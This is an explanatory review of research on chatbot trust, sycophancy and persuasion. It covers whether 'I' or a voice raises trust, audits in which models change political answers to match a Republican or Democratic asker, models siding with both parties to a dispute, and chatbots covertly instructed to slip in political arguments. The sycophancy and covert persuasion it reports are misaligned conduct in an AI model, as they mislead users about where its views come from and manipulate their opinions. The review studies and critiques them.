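In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as feeling happiness or fear, took slightly less. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw an answer supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants, and about 62% were correct. Participants switched 58% of the time when the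 advice contradicted them.

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice. A survey alone would have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people rely on it. The advice was about factual questions, such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany, to which feelings have little relevance. Colombatto and colleagues accept that beliefs about a chatbot's emotions may matter more when someone asks for relationship advice.

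Other experiments with a chatbot's personality are harder to interpret. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), eight chatbots expressed different personalities through their wording in conversations about a charitable cause. The personality affected how competent people thought the chatbot was, but had no significant effect on how far they trusted it. The trust result only just missed significance (p = 0.06), though, and the effect was as large as the one on perceived benevolence, which the researchers counted as significant. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders during the conversation and reported more trust afterwards than before. Everyone had the sliders, so the increase may have come just from having a pleasant conversation.

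### Voice and the word "I"

Apple's design advice for its voice assistant Siri said to avoid personal pronouns. Modern chatbots routinely say "I", and some critics want them to stop. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested whether saying "I" makes a difference. They had 2,165 Americans put 20 ready-made questions on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Its answers were identical except that they opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, while the others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

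Using "I" did not make the chatbot seem more human. It also had no overall effect on how accurate people thought the answers were, how risky it would be to rely on them, or whether people would check them elsewhere. When the chatbot used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, a result the abstract highlights, but rated its answers about careers as less accurate and more risky. Career advice involves more judgement than facts about a drug, so the result for careers may be the better guide to how people treat a chatbot's opinions. However, with five topics and several ratings, either result could be due to chance.

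The voice had a clearer effect. People who heard it considered the chatbot more human-like, by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and its answers more accurate, but they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 1,530 Americans aged 18 to 78. In every generation, the voice again made the chatbot seem more human-like and its answers more accurate. The word "I" again had no general effect.

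The 2024 experiment also shows how surveys can overstate the effect of anthropomorphism on trust. Participants who rated the system as more human-like also rated it as much more trustworthy. But when the researchers made the system more human-like by adding a voice, its trustworthiness ratings didn't change. People who like a system probably rate it highly on everything. The human-likeness questionnaire also included competence as one of its five items, so the questionnaire itself produced some of the correlation.

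Employees of Google, which sells a chatbot, co-wrote all four studies by Schimmelpfennig, Kadambi, Cohn and their colleagues. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions on human-like design, a position that suits Google's interests. However, their data are public, and Colombatto and colleagues, who work at universities, reached a compatible result with a different method.

### What follows for "I think"

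None of these experiments tested a chatbot statement like "I think the city should not cap rents." They covered food preferences, biology, country populations and medication, so applying their results to opinions is partly guesswork.

The weak results for "I found" may underestimate the effect of "I think". *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) classifies both "I" and hedges such as "maybe" as mild human-like cues, and "I think" combines the two. Even a search engine can "find" something, while "think" also implies having a mind.

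It is also unclear whether saying "I think" would raise or lower trust. The experiments suggest that people trust a chatbot mainly because it seems competent, and the phrase may make it sound less certain. Readers may instead take it as a sign of honesty. They can't check the chatbot's competence on a question of value, so signs of good faith, including warmth, may matter more there than in biology. Some readers may also assume that machines are objective, and "I think" could weaken that assumption.

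Kadambi and colleagues come closest to testing this. Some participants asked about relationships or a healthy lifestyle, and others asked about biology or American history. The personal topics made the chatbot seem more human (4.1 against 3.3 out of 7 in the warmth and competence group) but didn't significantly change trust. However, that group had only about 30 people per type of topic, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

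If a chatbot drops "I think" from "I think the city should not cap rents", as critics of the first person would prefer, the opinion looks more like a fact. Marking it as a view seems more valuable than avoiding whatever small amount of extra trust the pronoun creates. A developer who dislikes both versions could have the chatbot name the value behind its verdict: "If helping future tenants matters most, the case against caps is stronger." This wording doesn't imply that the chatbot has a mind, and it still shows readers where they might disagree.

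Another drawback of "I" is that it doesn't show who is responsible for the view. *Chatbots language design* (2021) found that people preferred chatbot answers that used "we" to those that used "I". If a landlords' association ran the chatbot, "we think" would also remind tenants that an organisation is responsible for the answer.

Even a convincing experiment on chatbots that say "I think" might not show whether any extra trust was misplaced, because researchers can check this only for factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong.

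People may also trust a chatbot's opinion more when it agrees with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes one of the few experiments in which chatbots took sides. People trusted a chatbot that opposed their view less than one that agreed with them or stayed balanced, and some criticised the opposing chatbot as rigid and inconsistent in its stance.

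## Does a chatbot's view depend on who is asking, and do users trust agreement more?

Users lose some trust in a chatbot that disagrees with them. A chatbot could avoid this by giving each user the answer they want, and language models do so to some extent. Training encourages this sycophancy because the people who rate replies tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers measure sycophancy in very different ways. Some count how often a model accepts a factual error, while others count how often it endorses what a user did in a quarrel, supports the user's politics or fails to question how the user describes a situation. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

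### The same questions from a Democrat and a Republican

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put political questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed only what the asker said about themselves. They tested the models in April 2026 and collected 30,990 responses. The main results come from 500 multiple-choice questions on which Democrats and Republicans had disagreed most in Pew surveys. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

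To score an answer, Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether it was closer to what Democrats or Republicans had told Pew. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, amounts here to the average number of steps between the model's answer and the answers of people in the group. Suppose a question on rent control has four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", and the model picks "somewhat favour". If Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across the four options, the model's distance from them is:

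0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.75 steps

If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, its distance from them is 1.2 steps, so the answer counts as closer to Democrats.

The table shows how often this happened. Its last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, in which the models also had to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range across six models) | Model guesses that the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
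|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models gave mostly Democratic answers by default and mostly Republican answers when the user was a conservative Republican. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, and only 14% to 15% of their answers to that user were still closer to Democrats.

These percentages make the change look bigger than it was. In the rent example, a single step from "somewhat favour" to "somewhat oppose" would be enough to make the answer closer to Republicans. On average, the conservative introduction moved the models away from Democrats by about 15% of the maximum distance, which is still a lot for one sentence with no argument about the issues.

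The models were much more consistent when the asker stayed the same. Törnberg and Schimmel ran the main conditions three more times, and the models usually picked the same option. A chatbot's view can therefore seem stable to each user but differ between users.

### Do models lean left because they think a researcher is asking?

The progressive introduction had much less effect than the conservative one. By the distance measure, the models moved about eight times as far right for a Republican as they did left for a Democrat.

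Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because a model infers who is asking even when the prompt doesn't identify them. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker of such a question, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The models also predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer. On this account, a model that seems to lean left by default is partly fitting its answers to an academic it infers is left-leaning, so telling it that the asker is a progressive changes little.

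Their own data suggest that this explains only a small part of the lean. They also introduced the asker as an "ordinary American", a retiree or a student doing homework. On the 30 most partisan questions, the ordinary American and the retiree moved the models' answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did, and the student made almost no difference. If models leaned left mainly because they tailored their answers to academics, those answers should have moved much further right for a retiree.

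The models' guesses about what the asker wants are also hard to interpret. A model may predict that an asker wants to hear a particular answer because it treats that answer as correct, whoever the asker is. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

Much of the asymmetry could be a ceiling effect. A model that already gives Democratic answers 73% of the time can rise by at most 27 points but fall by up to 73. If we take the midpoint of each range in the table, the progressive introduction closed a little under 60% of the gap to 100%, and the conservative one a little over 60% of the gap to zero. By this rough calculation, the two introductions had about equally strong effects.

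Törnberg and Schimmel also consider whether training has made models resist conservative users. They reject this because the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for a Republican, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six models and each model's shift is calculated from its starting point. A better reason to reject the idea is that all six models changed sides.

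### What a multiple-choice test can't show

A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer the way a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They doubt it explains all of it, because the models predicted that the asker wanted a particular answer even when the prompt contained nothing like an instruction.

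Few people announce their politics like this. A real user might mention a church group or a union meeting ten messages before asking about rent, and the chatbot might not respond to the hint. *AI Pandering* (2026) uses a more realistic design, in which language models play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok.

The one-letter format also rules out a balanced answer. In free text, a chatbot could give a Republican and a Democrat the same arguments about rent control in a different order, or it could give them opposite conclusions. The audit shows that a chatbot's stated view can change to match the user, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

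If chatbots often adjust their answers to a user's politics, that could help explain why Republicans trust chatbots' political information about as much as Democrats do, even though Americans who rate default answers see a left-wing slant in nearly every model. Some Republicans may be getting different answers from the ones the raters read.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

In personal disputes, too, a chatbot's view can depend on who is asking. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. With no special instructions, the model told both people in 25% of the pairs that they were not at fault. The share rose to 63% when the model was instructed to put agreement and validation first.

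*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

The paper's main finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The figures for general advice also count only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 885 of 3,027. So when models gave a clear verdict, they sided with the user far more often than people did, but most of their replies contained no clear verdict.

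### Does agreement earn trust, or does disagreement lose it?

People say they trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people spend a few minutes with GPT-5 discussing a contested topic, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment. The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random. Participants considered it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it agreed with them.

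The chatbot also acted as either an extrovert or an introvert, but matching the participant's personality did little to increase trust. Introverts even rated the introverted chatbot as less trustworthy and less competent. Agreement seems to matter more to people than having a similar personality.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when people had more at stake. They had 800 people describe a real conflict from their own lives to GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as justified or as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated its capability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, or a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. (They might not ask it for more verdicts, though, since the sycophantic and challenging chatbots in the three-week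 trial drew oracle-style requests at almost the same rate.)

These experiments compared a chatbot that agrees with one that disagrees. The difference in trust could arise because agreement raises trust, disagreement lowers it, or both. A neutral chatbot would help separate these explanations but is hard to build for personal conflicts. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, readers often took them as mild approval.

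Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss three topics, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was the ordinary model with no special instructions. The researchers told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They told the fourth, which they call "objective", to judge claims on their merits, point out problems in the user's reasoning and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

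People trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 on a five-point scale), but they didn't trust either sycophantic version significantly more. On its face, this suggests that disagreement lowers trust but extra agreement doesn't raise it.

However, even the ordinary model tended to agree with users. On tests with two possible answers, it gave the one that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while an even-handed model would average 50%. Its users may already have been favoring it for agreeing with them. The study also had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest benefit from extra sycophancy.

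Tone is another possible explanation. People rated the objective version as less respectful (3.66) than the most sycophantic version (4.47), despite its instructions to be respectful. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust, so tone is probably not the whole explanation.

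People gave lower trust ratings to the objective version, even though it was the hardest to talk out of a correct answer. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, and the objective version ended up with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Without pressure, all of them did about equally well on general knowledge questions. However, people rated the objective version after discussing policy and never saw it take the factual test.

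There also seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or divide money, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the way the person was leaning, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic one. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

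### Agreement can pass for objectivity

Users can discount a chatbot's flattery if they notice it, but they often don't notice it. In the preprint of the Reddit study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted how many participants called the chatbot objective, unbiased or neutral in their written impressions of it. Among participants whose chatbot took their side, 7% did, compared with 8% of those whose chatbot told them they were wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

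Cheng and colleagues write in the published version that participants "frequently" described the sycophantic models in such terms, which seems strong for 7%. But nobody asked participants about objectivity, so more of them may have considered the chatbot objective without mentioning it. The count does suggest that a chatbot told to approve of whatever the user did was about as likely to seem impartial as one told to disapprove, though neither was impartial.

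In another of the experiments, the more objective people considered their adviser, the more a sycophantic reply convinced them that they were in the right. The researchers didn't vary perceived objectivity at random, so people who were easily convinced may also have been more inclined to rate their adviser as objective.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Both kinds were following instructions to take a side, so the main difference was whether they took the user's side.

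People can notice a slant in their own favour, as many Democrats did when researchers asked them to judge chatbots' default answers. But the people in these experiments were discussing their own opinions.

It can also be reasonable to trust a source more because it agrees with you. Suppose a tenant is 80% sure that rent caps discourage building. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be well informed, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, in which case it is right half the time. The probability that a well-informed chatbot would agree with her is:

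0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be well informed or guessing. She expects a well-informed chatbot to agree with her with probability 0.74, and a guessing one with probability 0.5. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that it is well informed rises from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. Disagreement lowers her trust more than agreement raises it because she expected the chatbot to agree.

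But this reasoning only works if the chatbot would have given the same answer to someone with the opposite view. If it agrees with everyone, its agreement is no evidence that it is well informed, because a chatbot that was guessing would be just as likely to agree with her. She can't tell from her own conversation whether it agrees with everyone, because she sees only the answer it gave her.

### Does agreement make people more extreme?

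In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the more extreme attitudes, and the validation was mainly responsible for people's enjoyment. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found something similar for ranked-choice voting, in which voters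 rank the candidates. One-sided information strongly affected what people thought of the system, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own. Removing compliments from a chatbot's replies could therefore leave most of its effect on people's attitudes in place.

Selective facts can make people overconfident even if all of them are true. In the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, people try to discover the rule behind number sequences such as 2, 4, 6. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two", when the rule is just "increasing numbers". Someone who then sees 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 will grow more confident in the wrong guess, because both sequences fit it. Seeing a sequence like 3, 7, 50 would correct them, because it follows the real rule but doesn't fit their guess.

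Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person becomes overconfident if a chatbot picks examples to fit their guess without their knowing it. They tested this with a version of Wason's puzzle. People who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds (d = 0.24), and the model had about the same effect as one instructed to supply confirming examples.

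Conlon and Schwardmann provide the main evidence on the other side. They compared people who discussed a decision with a chatbot to people who decided without one. The chatbot favoured whichever option a person was leaning towards, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart, but even the more sycophantic version didn't.

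Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's replies contained enough useful information to outweigh the slant, and that people who expect some flattery allow for it. Frequent AI users converged more than occasional ones, which fits this explanation. The explanation is also consistent with the tenant's calculation, since someone who knows that a chatbot tends to agree will give less weight to its agreement.

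The conflict with the political experiments may be smaller than it looks. People probably have weaker prior opinions about how to divide money in an experiment than about abortion. Conlon and Schwardmann also report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some models instructed to agree or disagree. The evidence that sycophancy makes political views more extreme therefore comes from chatbots that were more one-sided than the ones people normally use.

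### Would it help to show several answers?

A chat window shows one answer, although the model could have produced others. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether people would trust a model less, and see it as less human, if they saw ten answers to the same question at once. Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, read a single answer from GPT-4, a plain list of ten, and another ten with similar passages highlighted. The questions included who invented the lightbulb and how a senior engineer can maintain a healthy work-life balance.

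Neither trust nor human-likeness changed significantly, but the study had so few participants that it could have detected only a fairly large effect. In interviews, some participants took similarity between the answers as a sign that the model was reliable. One said that wide disagreement would lower their trust, but also thought that a variety of answers made the model seem knowledgeable.

One question shows why similarity is a poor guide. Participants had to work out which of three unrelated girls has an elder brother, given that Keira is the oldest child in her family and that Clarissa, who has a brother, is the youngest in hers. The answer is Clarissa. In a set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight open by naming Keira, so someone who went with the majority would have been wrong.

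Similar answers could also mislead users about a chatbot's opinions. The models in the political audit usually gave the same asker the same answer each time. A Republican who saw ten answers about rent control might find that all ten oppose it and conclude that the chatbot has a firm view, while a Democrat might see ten in favour. To reveal this variation, an interface would have to show what the chatbot tells other people, for example by putting its answer to a tenant next to its answer to a landlord. Swoopes and colleagues didn't test this, and readers might find the comparison confusing.

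### When is it right to adapt to the user?

A chatbot can adapt to its user without being sycophantic. Törnberg and Schimmel compare what the models do to the way people normally adjust what they say to their audience. A doctor explains an illness differently to a child than to a colleague, but the diagnosis should stay the same.

The right answer sometimes depends on who is asking. A tenant who asks whether a rent cap would be good for her should get a different answer from a landlord who asks the same thing. A chatbot can also reasonably change its answer when a user offers a good argument or new evidence, and Naveed and Fain allowed for this in their instructions to the objective version. The conservative introduction in the political audit contained neither a good argument nor new evidence, and the question was about policy, not about what would benefit the asker.

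Rent control seems to be partly a question of values, with no single correct answer for a chatbot to abandon. If the chatbot has no view of its own, it may be more helpful to reason from the user's values, as a financial adviser does with a cautious client. But the adviser asks the client what she wants, while the models inferred it from a party label. A chatbot that assumes its Republican users oppose rent control would misjudge the 30% who, in the made-up survey above, favour it at least somewhat.

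The adviser also makes clear whose values the advice is based on. If a chatbot writes "Since you put property rights first, you would probably oppose rent caps", the user can see the assumption and correct it. If it writes "The city should not cap rents", she may think an independent source has confirmed her opinion.

Even when it is open about this, a chatbot should adapt only the part of the answer that depends on values. Whether caps reduce construction doesn't depend on how the user votes. She can test the chatbot by turning off its memory, opening a fresh chat, and asking again as someone who holds the opposite view. If the claims about construction change along with the verdict, the chatbot has adapted factual claims that should have stayed the same.

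## How far does a chatbot's view change what people think?

In some experiments, researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade people, for example to talk a tenant out of supporting rent control. In others, people ask a chatbot for information and its answers lean to one side. A chatbot told to persuade keeps returning to its case and rebuts each objection, while one that leans may only leave out an argument. The results of the two kinds of experiment are therefore not interchangeable, though news reports often treat them as if they were.

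### When an answer only leans

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study of the summaries that popular chatbots produce when people ask simple questions about historical events. The summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, although they weren't meant to. Dolan (2026) reports that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the information was accurate, which is possible because true facts can still add up to a one-sided answer.

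In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, a left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They created the lean with hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted by the science news site PsyPost). They also added instructions on particular topics, so the biased versions probably leaned further than an ordinary chatbot does.

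Participants first used the chatbot to learn about obscure policies. Two were causes that liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law, and two were conservative causes, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. About 80% of participants opened with "What is [topic]", and only 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion. Yet the right-leaning version moved Democrats towards the conservative causes. Their odds of a larger shift in that direction were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral version. The right-leaning version had an even larger effect on the liberal causes, with an odds ratio of about four in both parties.

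The left-leaning version didn't increase support for the liberal causes any more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also moved both parties to the left. People who have never heard of a policy may come to like it just by reading what it is for. A neutral answer can therefore change opinions too, and these experiments measure only the additional effect of the political lean.

In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. They drafted a budget, got the chatbot's feedback and revised it. When they revised their drafts, Democrats who used the right-leaning version moved an average of about 8% of the money from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who used the left-leaning version moved about 8% the other way. Fisher and colleagues also compared these changes with those of the neutral group, and four of the eight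 differences were statistically significant.

Nearly half of the participants in the budget task asked for the chatbot's opinion. Some may have copied its numbers without changing their minds about what a city needs, which would be reliance rather than opinion change. The leaning versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the right-leaning version stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the left-leaning one stressed equity and vulnerable residents.

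### Does it help to notice the lean or to know about AI?

Of the people who used a leaning version, 54% said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased. Their views shifted about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed the bias. This is worrying because users are often told to look out for bias, but the result isn't firm. Fisher and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. People also weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who noticed may have had the most one-sided conversations, which would have shifted their views further if they hadn't noticed.

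The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people is weaker still. Participants rated whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. Among Democrats asking about conservative causes, those who said they knew more shifted less to the right. Two of the budget results were in the same direction but fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

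It isn't clear that the statistical test could show whether knowing about AI protects people from a chatbot's bias. Fisher and colleagues write that they added AI knowledge to their model as a control variable. If that is all they did, the result means that knowledgeable Democrats ended up further left whichever version they used. To show protection, they would need to find that the gap in views between users of the leaning and neutral versions was smaller among knowledgeable people than among others. The same problem affects their test of whether noticing bias helped.

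### Framing, persuasion and a doubtful backfire

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change opinions just by presenting true facts in terms of certain values. In the study, 336 Americans discussed the defence budget with one of three chatbots. Before and after the discussion, they rated on an eight-point scale whether spending should go down or up.

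Support for spending rose by 0.18 points among people whose chatbot favoured an increase. It fell by 0.25 points among those with a neutral chatbot and by 0.44 points among those whose chatbot favoured cuts. Only the group whose chatbot favoured an increase differed significantly from the neutral group.

The study can't show that framing alone is enough to change what people think, because the hidden instructions told the two slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince the user". It is better evidence about gentle persuasion than about answers that just favor one side.

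Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position a chatbot argues for, but their data give little reason to think that this happened. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 wanted more defence spending afterwards. But so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. The paper also reports that over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that favoured an increase, but most of them didn't change their answer. Only 11% of the liberals who used that chatbot moved in the opposite direction, compared with 13% of those who used the neutral one.

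### How persuasive can a chatbot be?

The effects are much larger when researchers tell a chatbot to persuade people who have agreed to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders on UK policy questions. In the first experiment, the models raised agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters raised it by 8 points and members of the public by 5.

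The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Smithsonian magazine reports a similar finding from a 2025 study in the journal Science, in which the chatbots that gave the most information were both persuasive and the most prone to inaccurate claims.

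Much of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Opinions about well-known politicians may also be harder to shift than opinions about policy. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential race. After about six minutes, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her.

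### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

Researchers arranged all of those conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it slips in political arguments. They built an app similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

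In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to argue in only one or two sentences, and only when this fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the app without these instructions. After eight weeks, people in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

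| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (d) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| How much more biased the chatbot seemed (d) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The estimate of one percentage point is compatible with no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The change on the broader, three-question attitude scale was only just statistically significant.

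One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third of the group had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of people still never saw basic income mentioned.

We can adjust for this. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who had such a conversation, the average effect on them was about:

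0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so how rarely people heard the arguments can't be the whole explanation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot many openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those who gave it few, but their views didn't shift any further. A couple of sentences in an answer about taxes may be too little to change someone's mind.

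The timing of the measurements may also exaggerate the long-run gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it, while a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make a covert remark in the previous 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers chose it after seeing the data and people's own behaviour determined who was in it. The team cancelled a second survey that would have shown how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

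Some people noticed the covert arguments. Those who received them were slightly more likely than others to say that the app was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it no less than other people did.

In the third week of the study, the researchers ran a smaller test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the app. The app gave half of them a favourable view of social media and the other half a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. Someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed topic such as rent control gets a full answer rather than a passing remark, so this test is probably a better guide to the effect of a slanted answer than the eight weeks of hints.

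### What happens when people are told the chatbot is biased?

If chatbots persuade people because they seem neutral, then warning people that chatbots aren't neutral should make the chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this in the experiment described earlier. In December 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject.

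Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added true details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign and saw him photographed with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

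Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4. Without a warning, agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points after the conversation. With the strong warning, it fell by 0.86. The share of the change that disappeared was therefore:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

The confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%. The milder warning, which didn't mention Altman, reduced the change by 23%.

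The averages combine people who gave up the belief with people who only softened it. Without a warning, 34.4% completely reversed their view, either dropping the belief or choosing the economists' position instead. All of them had initially agreed at least moderately, so each person's agreement fell by at least two points. Together, they account for at least 0.69 points of the average fall of 1.20. With the strong warning, the share who completely reversed their view was more than a third lower, at 22.1%.

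The 28% may be an underestimate. Everyone in the experiment had agreed with the belief when first asked, and some would have given a lower answer the second time without talking to a chatbot. We can't tell how many, because the experiment had no control group of believers who discussed something else. If 0.2 points of the fall in each group would have happened anyway, the warning removed 0.34 of the 1.00 points caused by the chatbot, or 34%.

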